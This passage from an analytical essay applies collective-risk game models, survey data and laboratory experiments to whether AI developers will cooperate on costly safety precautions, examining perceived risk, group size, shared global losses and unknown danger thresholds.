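and r and m no longer enter as a product. Take the example of six members again, with a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of holdings. Under the original formula, cooperation needs a perceived risk of at least 29 per cent. With logarithmic value, 7 per cent is enough. A disaster that destroys only a tenth can never justify the same precautions, even if it is certain.

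This version also fails for extinction. If m is 1, the logarithm is infinite, so any risk above zero justifies giving up any share of one's holdings short of all of them, as long as the contribution has some chance of deciding the outcome. A one-in-a-trillion risk would justify giving up 99 per cent of them. Few people would accept that, so neither formula can simply be extended to a total loss.

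Another difficulty, separate from attitudes to risk, is that the magnitude m is a share of the actor's own holdings, so it cannot exceed 1. For a company whose holdings are its assets, m is 1 for both bankruptcy and human extinction, because m does not include the loss to everyone else who would die or to everyone who would never be born. The product rule is a fair approximation for a scandal or a lost contract. But it probably understates how hard an actor who fears ruin would try to avoid extinction, and it leaves out most of what makes extinction worse than ruin.

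### Developers who disagree about the danger

The models so far assume that every actor holds the same belief about r, but AI researchers disagree about the risk. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put at least a 10 per cent chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found two camps, which regard AI as either a controllable tool or an agent that people may be unable to control. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that things go very badly at 25 per cent.

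Such differences matter a great deal in the model. In the example of six members, an actor with r at 5 per cent will never find precautions worthwhile if they cost more than about 1.7 per cent of its holdings, while for one with r at 25 per cent the limit is 8.6 per cent. But the survey answers give the overall chance of catastrophe, whereas r is the chance of catastrophe *if too few actors cooperate*. Someone who thinks that failure to cooperate would be disastrous half the time, but expects cooperation to fail only one time in ten, would answer 5 per cent. Two people who give the same answer may therefore have very different reasons to take precautions.

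Disagreement lowers cooperation even if the average belief stays the same. If all actors put the risk at 0.5, 63 per cent of them cooperate at the coexistence point, and 86 per cent of groups are safe. If instead half of them put it at 0.8 and half at 0.2, and each acts on its own belief, the less worried half never cooperates, because 0.2 is below the minimum of 0.29. The more worried half can all cooperate, but they are only 50 per cent of the population, so 66 per cent of groups are safe.

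Merhej and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. They put 200 agents into groups of six, half of them at high risk and half at low risk, and let them learn from their own results which choice gave the higher payoff. The wider the gap in risk between the two halves, the less the population cooperated and the fewer groups reached the target. The high-risk agents contributed more, but not enough to make up for the low-risk agents.

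The paper argues that actors behave the same way whether they differ in the danger they face or only in the danger they perceive. That is correct for actors who calculate from their beliefs, but the simulated agents learn from the losses they suffer, and a mistaken belief causes no losses to learn from. The simulations are therefore better evidence about unequal exposure, such as between a rich country and a poor one, than about disagreement among experts who would all suffer the same catastrophe.

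Raising the perceived risk in only part of the population can also fail to increase cooperation. If everyone puts the risk at 0.5 and a campaign convinces half of them that it is 0.8, the coexistence point stays at 63 per cent. The convinced half all cooperate, the chance of being pivotal falls, and members of the other half stop cooperating until the total is back where it was. A campaign among the least worried would do more, since their perceived risk determines where the total settles.

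### When the danger changes with behaviour

In the models discussed so far, perceived risk is fixed, but *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that it is unlikely to stay fixed as countries change their policies. The risk from AI could also change, falling with precautions and rising with neglect.

In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) model risk and the cost of cooperating as changing along with players' behaviour. Defectors raise the risk and cooperators lower it. The cost of cooperating rises with the risk and with the number of defectors, on the grounds that each cooperator bears a larger burden when few others cooperate.

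Neglect raises the danger in such a system, but the greater danger need not make the actors cooperate. For every setting of the model, there is a stable state in which nobody cooperates, the risk is at its maximum and precautions cost the most. It is stable because a lone cooperator cannot save its group. Some settings also have stable states with a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and the starting levels of cooperation, risk and cost decide which state the population reaches. In the numerical examples, groups of eight need five cooperators. Even if disaster is certain and precautions stay at their lowest cost, cooperation grows only if about 24 per cent already cooperate. At the highest cost, the figure is about 36 per cent.

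In this model, cooperation also lowers the risk, which weakens the reason to cooperate. Some populations therefore settle at a moderate level of risk that keeps enough actors cooperating. Wang and colleagues assume the strength of these feedbacks rather than estimating it from data, so the model shows what can happen but not how likely it is.

Actors may also find out how great the risk is. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) drew a new risk between 0 and 1 at random for each game. Some actors always cooperate and some always defect. A third type pays a fee to learn the risk and cooperates only if it exceeds the level the actor will tolerate. A developer that tests each new system for dangerous abilities, and takes costly precautions only if the results are bad enough, behaves much like this third type.

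These adaptive actors do best when the fee is low and their tolerance of risk is moderate. If their tolerance is low, the population cooperates more and more groups succeed than with only fixed cooperators and defectors. If it is high, there is less cooperation and fewer groups succeed than without them. An adaptive actor with a tolerance of 0.2 cooperates in 80 per cent of games, compared with only 20 per cent at a tolerance of 0.8. Better information about the danger therefore helps only if actors are willing to act when the risk is moderate. Zhou and colleagues also assume that an actor who pays the fee always learns the true risk, which no test of an AI system can guarantee.

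### Is it safer to overstate the danger?

If perceived risk drives cooperation, someone who wants cooperation has a motive to exaggerate the risk. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend estimating the risks and consequences accurately, but they add that overstating them may do less harm than understating them, since failing to cooperate when it matters is worse than cooperating unnecessarily. They note that this argument is common in writing on existential risk.

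The six-member example illustrates this. Suppose that the true risk is 50 per cent but everyone believes it is 20 per cent. Nobody cooperates, and an actor who starts with 100 expects to keep 50. With the correct belief, the population could settle at 63 per cent cooperators and keep 87 on average, so understating the risk lowers the average payoff by 37. Suppose instead that there is no danger but everyone believes the risk is 50 per cent. The average actor then loses about 6 to needless precautions.

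Exaggerating the risk can help even when the true risk is too low for accurate beliefs to produce cooperation. If the true risk is 20 per cent and everyone knows it, nobody cooperates and each expects to keep 80. If everyone believes instead that it is 50 per cent, they keep 91 on average. In this example the population gains from the false belief whenever the true risk is above about 7 per cent, while actors who know the true risk start to cooperate only at 29 per cent. Between those two figures, precautions would benefit the group but not the individual, so actors who know the true risk free-ride. The false belief overcomes this free-riding, but a subsidy or an enforceable rule would do so without deceiving anyone.

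The calculation assumes that everyone believes the exaggeration and goes on believing it, and that enough actors cooperate at the start. If only 5 per cent do, the population stays below the barrier even when everyone believes disaster is certain. If some actors believe the claim and others come to distrust whoever made it, they will disagree about the risk, and this kind of disagreement lowered the share of safe groups from 86 to 66 per cent. In the 2020 experiment, players who saw the risk fall also gave less than players who had faced the lower risk from the start. The parallel is loose, because the risk really had fallen and nobody had misled the players, but the result suggests that a campaign whose figures turn out to be too high may end up with less cooperation than one that gave accurate figures from the start.

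Unneeded precautions may cost an actor more than a tenth of its holdings. If they delay useful medicines, they also harm people outside the group. Szekely and colleagues raise a related worry. Groups in their game would be better off not contributing when the risk is below one half, so a norm of contributing could do harm if it took hold at those risks. In models where developers also compete for a prize, a greater shared danger may not deter them at all.

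The asymmetry is a good reason to lean towards caution when the evidence leaves a wide range of possible risks. It does not justify publishing a figure one believes is too high. An honest range with an alarming upper end gives actors the same reason for caution, and it would still be correct if the true figure turned out to be near the bottom.

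## Why do small groups do better, and does that hold for a global catastrophe?

A higher perceived risk makes the condition for cooperation, rm × P > c, easier to meet. A larger group usually makes it harder, because P, the chance that one actor's choice decides whether the group reaches its threshold, tends to shrink as the group grows. LaCroix and Mohseni, like Santos and Pacheco, conclude that many small agreements have a better chance than one worldwide agreement. Their mathematics mostly supports this for harms that stay within a group. The advantage of small groups largely disappears in a global catastrophe, because its harm crosses group boundaries.

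### Why a larger group weakens cooperation

The table assumes that half of a group must cooperate. It gives each member's chance of being pivotal at the share of cooperators that makes this chance highest. The last column applies that chance to actors who hold 100 and expect to lose half of it if the group falls short.

| Group size | Cooperators needed | Highest chance of being pivotal | Highest cost worth paying |
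|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.44 | 22 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.26 | 13 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.18 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.08 | 4 |

With a threshold of one half, the highest possible value of P is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group halves it. In the five-developer example, P has to exceed 0.2 for precautions to be worthwhile, and it can reach 0.375. With the same cost and expected loss, P cannot exceed 0.18 for twenty developers who need ten cooperators, so cooperation fails whatever share of them cooperates at first.

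LaCroix and Mohseni explain why small groups do better by considering two extremes. An actor alone in its group ensures success by cooperating. In an enormous group, one actor makes almost no difference, so cooperators and defectors succeed equally often, but defectors keep what cooperators give up. LaCroix and Mohseni compare this to the paradox of voting, in which a single vote almost never decides an election.

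In a large group, a member's chance of being pivotal also falls more sharply when the others' probability of cooperating moves away from the level that maximizes that chance. If each of the other members of the five-developer group cooperates with a probability of 60 per cent, a member is pivotal 35 per cent of the time. If 97 of UNESCO's 193 member states must ratify an agreement, a state's chance of being pivotal is at most about 6 per cent, and it drops to about 0.1 per cent when each of the others ratifies with a probability of 60 per cent.

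### Fixed and proportional thresholds

The number of cooperators needed may not grow in proportion to group size, so Santos and Pacheco compared two cases, using groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 48 in a population of 50, with a cost-to-risk ratio of 0.1. In one case every group needs two cooperators, and in the other it needs half of its members to cooperate. They found more cooperation in small groups in both cases, and they expect real problems to fall between the two.

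The two cases differ in what goes wrong as groups grow. The figures below, which are not in their paper, come from applying the condition P > c/r to the same group sizes in a population much larger than any group.

| Group size | Two needed: cooperators at the coexistence point | Two needed: groups that succeed | Half needed: coordination barrier | Half needed: cooperators at the coexistence point | Half needed: groups that succeed |
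|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 97% | 4% | 80% | 97% |
| 8 | 43% | 92% | 19% | 70% | 94% |
| 12 | 29% | 91% | 27% | 65% | 91% |
| 24 | 15% | 89% | 38% | 58% | 85% |
| 48 | 7% | 88% | 45% | 53% | 71% |

When two cooperators are always enough, cooperation falls with group size mostly because larger groups need a smaller share of cooperators. As groups grow from four to 48 people, the share of cooperators falls from 80 to 7 per cent, but the share of groups that succeed falls only from 97 to 88 per cent. The barrier also becomes lower, because two cooperators are easier to find among 48 people than among four.

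When half the group must cooperate, larger groups do worse. As groups grow, the barrier rises from 4 to 45 per cent and the coexistence point falls towards it. In groups of 48, a population that starts above the barrier settles at 53 per cent cooperators. This is only about 8 percentage points above the barrier, so random changes could easily push the population below it, where cooperation dies out. Even at the coexistence point, nearly three groups in ten fail. The case for small groups therefore depends on whether a bigger group needs proportionally more cooperators, which is an open question for AI. Twenty developers may need more careful members than five do, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

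### A flaw in the proof

LaCroix and Mohseni support their claim with simulations and a proof in an appendix. The proof is meant to show that, with a fixed threshold share p*, selection for cooperation falls as groups grow in every state where the population contains both cooperators and defectors. A small example, newly calculated from the paper's definitions, shows that this claim is too strong.

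Suppose the threshold is one half and one actor in ten cooperates. The model rounds up, so groups of three and four both need two cooperators. The chance P that one member's choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 in a group of three and 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243 in a group of four, so each member has more influence in the larger group. If precautions cost 10 and the expected loss is 50, cooperation grows only when P exceeds 0.2. From this starting point, it therefore shrinks in groups of three and grows in groups of four. Both sizes meet the proof's conditions.

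The mistake is in the derivative with respect to group size, N. The probability of each possible group, the number of cooperators required, and the share of each group that cooperates all depend on N, but the derivative treats the first two as constants.

A weaker version of the claim is true. The example works because rounding makes the threshold two thirds for a group of three and one half for a group of four. If the threshold is exactly the same share of the group at each size, as it is for groups of 4, 6 and 8 that need half their members, then P falls with size in every state. In such cases P equals p*/x times the probability that a random group contains exactly n* cooperators, and that probability always falls as the group grows. The trend also holds for the peak values in the first table. But rounding matters most in very small groups, which the paper recommends, so a group of four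 may do better than a group of three.

### When one disaster strikes every group

In the models so far, a group that reaches its threshold is safe even if every other group fails. That assumption may suit a scandal over one laboratory's careless use of personal data, but an AI catastrophe would also harm the groups that had reached their thresholds.

Milinski and Marotzke (2022) raise this objection to the model in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*. They point out that reaching its target doesn't help the Netherlands if Germany fails, because both countries will have the same climate. In the experiments they describe, small groups could escape disaster only if they jointly reached a global target.

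The simplest way to represent a shared loss is to treat the whole population as one group. In *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014) enlarged the groups while keeping the population fixed. Cooperation was then possible over a much narrower range of cost-to-risk ratios, so groups that made up more of the population needed a higher perceived risk to cooperate.

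If the group is the whole population, imitation leads to defection even when disaster is certain. Imitation favours cooperators only because their groups contain more cooperators, on average, than defectors' groups do. In a population of Z actors with groups of N, the average difference is 1 − (N − 1)/(Z − 1) cooperators. With 50 actors, it is 0.94 for groups of four, 0.53 for groups of 24 and 0.04 for groups of 48. When everyone is in one group, the difference is zero and everyone faces the same chance of disaster, so defectors are better off because they did not contribute.

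This also changes how to interpret Santos and Pacheco's results for their largest groups. In a very large population, a small share of cooperators can persist when groups of 48 need two cooperators to succeed. In a population of only 50, cooperating instead of defecting raises an actor's chance of being in a successful group by at most about 4 percentage points. At a cost-to-risk ratio of 0.1, it would have to raise that chance by 10 points for cooperation to spread, so cooperation always tends to shrink.

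But part of this result comes from the copying rule. In the five-developer game, if a pivotal cooperator copies a better-off defector, the group fails and the cooperator ends up worse off. A pivotal cooperator that works out the consequences of its own choice keeps cooperating. With only one group and one disaster, the model's predictions therefore depend heavily on which rule developers follow, and a large company deciding on precautions against a catastrophe seems more likely to work out the consequences than to copy.

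Calculating actors also find it harder to cooperate when the loss is shared. The table covers a hypothetical 100 developers in twenty groups of five, with an expected loss of 50 out of 100. It gives the highest cost at which precautions can still be worth taking, for the most favourable share of cooperators, under three assumptions about the disaster. These figures again come from the pivotal condition, not from a published model.

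| What prevents the disaster | Highest cost worth paying, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Each group bears its own loss and needs three cooperators | 19 |
| All 100 developers share one loss, and 60 of them must cooperate | 4 |
| All 100 developers share one loss, and every group must have three cooperators | 3 |

In the second row, sorting the developers into groups doesn't affect anyone's choice, because only the total counts. In the third row, it makes matters slightly worse, because a developer's precautions matter only if its own group would fail without them and all nineteen other groups succeed. Suppose that 76 per cent cooperate, which is the coexistence point when groups bear their own losses and precautions cost 10. Each group succeeds about 91 per cent of the time, but all twenty succeed together only 14 per cent of the time. A developer's chance of being pivotal falls from 20 to 3 per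 cent, so precautions that cost 10 save only about 1.5 on average, and the developers have no reason to keep taking them.

Small groups did well in the original model because their members could secure their own safety through their own efforts. In a global catastrophe, all groups share the loss, so members cannot do this however small their group is.

The objection also weakens another of LaCroix and Mohseni's recommendations, to let actors choose whom they cooperate with. Careful actors who join together are more likely to reach their threshold, and others may then follow their example. This works well if each group bears its own loss, because careful groups can avoid the losses that careless ones suffer. But if the loss is shared, a careless developer elsewhere can still destroy a group made up entirely of careful ones, which will also have spent resources on precautions.

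### Local agreements inside a global one

LaCroix and Mohseni concede that their advice is hard to apply to UNESCO, whose member states are "neither small nor decentralised". They suggest that UNESCO could provide a framework of principles and let each state decide how to apply them, much as Canada divides powers between its federal and provincial governments. For a harm confined to one country, such as biased software in its courts, this creates the small groups that do better in the model. For a global catastrophe, it changes who decides on the precautions but not who suffers if they fail, so the incentives stay close to those in the second and third rows of the table.

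A better reply comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for work on how communities manage shared resources. She favoured a *polycentric* approach to climate change, in which many decision-makers, from households to governments, act on their own and adjust to one another. Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, gives two main reasons to prefer this to a single global negotiation: it allows more experimentation and learning, and it increases communication. Neither reason depends on a group being able to escape a global disaster alone. Learning is less useful against a catastrophe that can happen only once, though developers could still learn from one another which tests catch dangerous abilities before release.

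Ostrom's argument also relies on local benefits. A household that insulates its home has lower bills whether or not other households do the same. Such benefits reduce the net cost of cooperating. When 100 developers share one loss and 60 must cooperate, precautions are worthwhile only if their net cost to each developer is at most about 4. Precautions that cost 10 would therefore have to bring the developer other benefits worth at least about 6, for instance because the same testing prevented costly failures in its own products. Local benefits can support cooperation in large groups too, but they would help least with precautions that guard only against a catastrophe.

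Santos and Pacheco also model overlapping groups, where each actor in a network belongs to one group centred on itself and one centred on each of its neighbours. They simulated 500 actors in groups of seven on average, where a few actors had many connections and most had few. At high risk, more actors cooperated at the coexistence point than when everyone belonged to groups of the same size. With a fixed threshold, large groups reach it easily, so well-connected cooperators at their centres do well and members of smaller groups copy them. Pacheco and colleagues add that this advantage disappears when the risk is low. AI developers are plausibly connected in this way through partnerships, industry bodies and national regulators. But each group in the simulation still has its own threshold and its own loss, so the result shows how a norm might spread through a network without solving the problem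 of a loss shared by all groups.

### What happened when experimenters divided the groups

Milinski and Marotzke tested Ostrom's idea in the laboratory with 396 students. Each played in a group of nine and received €40. Over ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round into a climate account. If the nine together paid in less than €180, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90 per cent. There were four versions:

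- Ten groups of nine played without any division.
- Twelve groups split into three teams of three, and each player earned a bonus if their team came close to a target of €60. The bonus started at €0.50 for a team total of €52 and rose to €8 at €60, and players kept it even if the nine failed.
- Twelve groups split into teams that could vote to fine one another.
- Ten groups split into teams with neither bonuses nor fines.

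The experiment avoids the flaw in the models because only the total paid by all nine players could prevent the disaster. Groups divided into teams with bonuses did best. They paid in significantly more than €180 on average, and more than the undivided groups, whose average was close to the target. Their players paid nothing in 2.1 of the ten rounds on average, compared with 3.0 in undivided groups. Milinski and Marotzke report about 30 per cent more success in reaching the global target.

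They conclude that the experiment supports the polycentric approach. It shows the benefit of bonuses more clearly than the benefit of dividing players into teams. The successful version had both teams and bonuses, while the undivided groups had neither, and a player who paid a fair share of €20 could get €8 of it back. Comparing the undivided groups with groups that had teams but neither bonuses nor fines would isolate the effect of division. The experiment included both kinds of group, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The result is consistent with the idea that local benefits help by lowering the net cost, but leaves open whether small teams help by themselves.

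Groups that could issue fines paid in no more than groups that could not, even though teams used fines about nine times per group. The teams that paid least received the most fines, but the fines also hit members who had paid their share. Those members then paid an average of €1.97 per round, compared with €2.37 for similar players in groups without fines.

This contrasts with the model of Pacheco and colleagues, in which local institutions that punish defectors helped a great deal, especially at low risk, while a single global institution helped only a little. But in the model, an institution fines individual defectors in its own group, and a group that enforces its own rules protects itself, whereas in the experiment, teams fined whole teams, and no team could protect itself on its own. Fining a whole country or company for the conduct of a few careless people may provoke the same resentment,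 but the experiment gives little evidence about rules that penalize only the person responsible.

### What happened when experimenters changed the group size

The clearest evidence on group size itself comes from Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*. They put 351 students in Kunming, China, into groups of 3, 7 or 11. The rules resembled those of the German experiment. Each player had 40 units and could invest 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds, and a group reached its target if its members invested an average of 20 units each. A group that fell short had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. In about half of the groups, players could also answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected the group to reach its target, and everyone saw the majority's answers.

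| Group size | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | around 10% | around 20% |

Success fell steeply with group size whether or not players could communicate. There were only eight groups of each kind at the two larger sizes, so a success rate of around 10 per cent means that a single group succeeded. But the team repeated the experiment with 126 volunteers from northern China and 112 from 33 countries, and found nearly the same success rates.

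Small groups succeeded more often even though average investment per person did not vary significantly with group size. The sharp target may explain part of the difference. When people give slightly too little on average, one generous member can still bring a group of three up to the target, while in a group of eleven individual differences tend to cancel out. With so few groups, the experiment may also have missed a real difference in how much people gave.

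Whatever the cause, the experiment measured how well student groups of different sizes coordinate when they have no money to gain from it, because at a risk of 50 per cent, as in the 2008 experiment, success and contributing nothing pay the same on average. Repeating the experiment at a higher risk, where success clearly pays better, would be useful.

In this experiment, each group had its own target and its own loss, and small groups did better than large ones. This is evidence that a shared danger is easier to manage when few actors can cause it. The result does not support dividing a large population into small groups, and it differs from the claim LaCroix and Mohseni make when they recommend small, decentralised agreements.

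### If only a few developers matter

The claim about small worlds may be the more useful one for AI. If only a handful of companies can build systems that could cause a catastrophe, the relevant group is small even though the loss is global. As in the earlier example, if there are five such developers and three must cooperate, each has up to a 0.375 chance of being pivotal, and precautions are worth taking at a cost of up to 19 out of 100. The calculation still holds when the rest of humanity shares the loss, because people who cannot take the precautions don't make any developer less likely to be pivotal.

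This reply holds only if nobody besides the five can cause the disaster. If fifteen more developers can build equally dangerous systems, leaving them out makes a pact easier to negotiate, but the pact only protects the five if the other fifteen also take precautions or the five can stop them.

The number of capable developers can also change. Suppose it grows from five to twenty while the cost of precautions, the expected loss and the required share of one half stay the same. A developer's best possible chance of being pivotal then falls from 0.375 to 0.18. If precautions cost 10 and the expected loss is 50, that chance must be at least 0.2 for precautions to be worthwhile. The original five would therefore lose their good reason to cooperate once there were twenty developers and none knew what the others would do.

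## How many must cooperate, and what if nobody knows the number?

A group of six developers might be safe if one of them takes precautions, or only if all six do. A higher threshold is harder to reach, but more actors cooperate once a population has reached it. Santos and Pacheco conclude that "stringent requirements" raise a group's chances of coordinating, while LaCroix and Mohseni, using nearly the same model, conclude that cooperation is more likely to succeed when a smaller share of the group has to cooperate. These conclusions seem to conflict, but both are right because they measure different things.

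### One group, six possible thresholds

In the table, each group has six members, who hold 100 each. Precautions cost a member 10, and a group with too few cooperators is certain to lose everything. Cooperation therefore grows whenever a member's chance of being pivotal exceeds 0.1. The figures come from applying that condition to a large population.

| Cooperators needed | Coordination barrier | Coexistence point | Groups that succeed there | Highest cost ever worth paying |
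|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 37% | 94% | almost 100 |
| 2 | 2% | 57% | 94% | 41 |
| 3 | 12% | 74% | 95% | 35 |
| 4 | 26% | 88% | 97% | 35 |
| 5 | 43% | 98% | 99% | 41 |
| 6 | 63% | everyone | 100% | almost 100 |

If groups of six need only one cooperator each, the population settles at 37 per cent cooperation from almost any starting point. If all six must cooperate, the population reaches universal cooperation, but only if it starts above 63 per cent. Santos and Pacheco describe the same trade-off. When precautions cost little relative to the risk, a higher threshold raises both the level at which cooperation settles and the level it must start above, though they mention only the first effect in their summary.

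The benefit of a stricter threshold is also smaller than it looks from the coexistence points. Members keep between 88 and 90 on average at the stable state, however many cooperators the group needs. Raising the threshold makes more groups safe, but more of their members have to cooperate.

Which threshold is better for cooperation therefore depends on how much of the population cooperates at the start. If 30 per cent initially take precautions, cooperation survives when a group needs up to four cooperators and dies out when it needs five or six. If 80 per cent do, cooperation grows when a group needs five but shrinks when it needs three, because hardly anyone's choice then affects whether the group reaches the threshold. So a lower threshold does not always favour cooperation, and LaCroix and Mohseni do not offer a proof that it does. Their appendix covers the cost of cooperating, group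 size and the expected loss, but their claim about the threshold rests on simulations.

The simulations do point to something real, which is how a population divides its time between two stable states. In a large population where random switches are rare, the cooperative state prevails over the long run if

rm × s / N > c × x

where x is the coexistence point and s is the share of groups that succeed there. The left side adds up all the gains from being pivotal that push the population from universal defection to the coexistence point, and the right side adds up the costs that pull it back. With a cost of 10, all six thresholds in the table pass this test. With a cost of 20, thresholds of one, two and three pass, and thresholds of four, five and six fail. A cooperative state still exists in the failing cases, but the population rarely visits it. LaCroix and Mohseni found the same pattern,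 and wrote that reaching and keeping such a state "may be vanishingly unlikely".

The last column also shows that expensive precautions are hardest to sustain when about half the group must cooperate. At a cost of 38, cooperation is possible when two or five members must cooperate, but not when three or four must.

From their results, Santos and Pacheco recommend local agreements with tough requirements, and LaCroix and Mohseni recommend modest proposals that ask for a few specific things. But drafters can set only how many signatures bring an agreement into force, not how many careless developers the world can survive. If safety requires all six developers to cooperate, an agreement that needs only three signatures will take effect sooner, but the danger will remain.

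### Which number fits AI?

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, separates situations that depend on a single actor from those that depend on a combination of actors. In a catastrophe, the single actor could be one whose failure ruins everyone or one whose success saves everyone, so with the combination there are three cases. Imitation cannot sustain cooperation when all developers share one loss, so the percentages below are best read as how likely a developer thinks each of the others is to take precautions.

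**One reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.** Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and it corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The argument for it is that software spreads easily. If one company loses control of a dangerous system, or lets someone steal it, the harm could reach every country, and other companies' care with their own systems would not make this one safer.

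In this case nobody gains by free-riding, because when everyone else complies, a developer that pays 10 saves 100. De Neufville and Baum point out that collective action is generally easier when individual and group interests converge in this way. The remaining problem is trust. A developer should take precautions if it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that *all* the others will. With six developers, it must think each of the other five at least 63 per cent likely to comply. The figure rises to 89 per cent with twenty developers and 98 per cent with a hundred. If even one developer is known to put the risk below 10 per cent, cooperation fails, because that developer will not pay and the others then have no reason to.

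The weak point of this reading is that it assumes careful developers can do nothing about a careless one. If they could detect a runaway system and help shut it down, the world could tolerate some recklessness, and the threshold would be lower than full cooperation.

**Total effort counts.** Climate change is the standard example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. The parallel for AI is a shared stock of knowledge and defences. Better tests for dangerous abilities, better security and more people who can spot a faulty safety argument all add to it, and it matters little who supplies them. Developers would then need to do some total amount of work, and the middle rows of the table are a rough guide. Free-riding is worst in this case, because each contributor can hope that another will take its place.

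The analogy with emissions is weaker for precautions. A country can offset a tonne of its neighbour's emissions by cutting a tonne of its own, but a company cannot make up for another company's failure to test by testing its own model twice.

**One success protects everyone.** Suppose that a company or a public laboratory finds a reliable way to keep advanced AI systems under control, and publishes it. Everyone could then use the method, including those who paid nothing towards it. There is no barrier in this case, and the incentive to act is strongest when nobody else is trying. But each developer may wait for another to do the work. If six developers decide independently and each is as likely to act as the coexistence point implies, there is about a 6 per cent chance that none does. With a hundred developers the chance rises to almost 10 per cent, even though far more of them could act.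 Developers that can talk to one another can easily solve this by agreeing on who does the work and sharing its cost.

This reading is much more attractive for research than for safety as a whole, because a method protects nobody until developers use it. If using it is expensive or slows a product down, each developer must again choose whether to take precautions, and the threshold may require all developers to adopt the method.

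AI developers are therefore probably playing at least two games at once. Discovering how to build safe systems looks like a problem that one success, or enough total effort, could solve. Applying the discovery looks closer to a weakest-link problem. It is harder to sustain because nearly everyone must take part, and a developer has little reason to start until it trusts the rest. De Neufville and Baum reach a compatible view after comparing government regulation, private markets and self-organising communities. They conclude that no single type of solution is likely to handle every collective-action problem that AI raises.

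### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the models so far, the actors know how many of them must cooperate. Real actors must work out this number from a danger threshold, such as a temperature or a level of AI capability beyond which disaster becomes possible, and they may not know where the threshold is.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, used an experiment based on a game-theoretic model to test how two kinds of uncertainty affect cooperation. Players could be unsure where a threshold was, or how much damage they would suffer if they crossed it. When players knew the threshold's location, the fear of crossing it turned the negotiation into a coordination game, and collective action to avoid crossing it was "virtually assured", even when the damage was uncertain. When they were unsure of the location, the game turned back into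 a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapsed.

The difference depends on what happens to a pivotal developer, one whose precautions decide whether the group succeeds. Suppose twenty developers each hold 100 and precautions cost 10. If a group that falls short may lose anything from half of its holdings to all of them, the loss is 75 per developer on average, so a pivotal developer still saves far more than it pays. Uncertainty about how many careful developers are needed instead lowers each developer's chance of being pivotal. If the number could equally well be anything from 1 to 20, each additional careful developer has a one-in-twenty chance of being pivotal. When failure would take all 100, its precautions save 5 on average and cost 10.

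The table shows what happens in between if falling short means losing everything for certain. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not describe the experiment.

| How many of the 20 must take precautions | Most that one developer's precautions save, on average | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 10 | 100 | nobody, or 10 |
| equally likely to be any number from 8 to 12 | 20 | nobody, or 12 |
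| equally likely to be any number from 5 to 15 | 9 | nobody |
| equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20 | 5 | nobody |

In the bottom two rows, each developer would keep 90 if all of them took precautions and nothing if none did. Each still does better by leaving the precautions to others, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is possible with fewer than ten equally likely positions for the threshold and impossible with more than ten. A little uncertainty can increase cooperation, as in the second row, where twelve developers take precautions instead of ten because the threshold could be at the upper end of its range.

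The same problem appears when actors imitate one another instead of calculating. In *Evolutionary escape from the climate dilemma*, a commentary on the climate models of Pacheco and colleagues, the economist Alessandro Tavoni (2014) notes that groups in those models succeed much less often when they know only the distribution of possible thresholds. He calls this an important caveat to the modelers' optimism. He adds that better knowledge of the threshold is itself a public good that somebody has to pay for. It may be easier to supply than precautions, since a single good measurement, once published, serves everyone.

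### What an unknown threshold means for AI

Climate negotiators disagree about which temperature or concentration of carbon dioxide is dangerous, as Tavoni observes, but they agree on how to measure both. AI developers have no comparable scale. It is unclear which abilities would make a system capable of causing a catastrophe, how far safety methods could compensate for those abilities, and whether one developer, several or all of them would need to be careful to prevent it.

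Barrett and Dannenberg's result would then predict that AI developers will agree on a goal of avoiding catastrophe but fail to act on it. Barrett and Dannenberg offer the result as an explanation of why countries agree on such a goal but "act as if they were blind to this risk". AI has many agreed principles, and LaCroix and Mohseni cite a study which found that ethical codes have practically no influence on what professionals in the technology industry do. That fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because developers might also ignore a code if they do not believe in the danger or if nobody enforces the code.

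The prediction also depends on how many developers there are. In a small enough group, not knowing the threshold is harmless and even useful. If five developers think the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to five, each of them cuts the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points by taking precautions, whatever the others do. If precautions cost 10, all five should take them. In general, when every possible threshold is equally likely, precautions are worthwhile for everyone if rm/N is greater than c, and for no one if it is smaller. If missing the threshold means certain loss of everything they hold, and precautions cost 10, the dividing line is ten developers. If the expected loss is half of what they hold, it is five.

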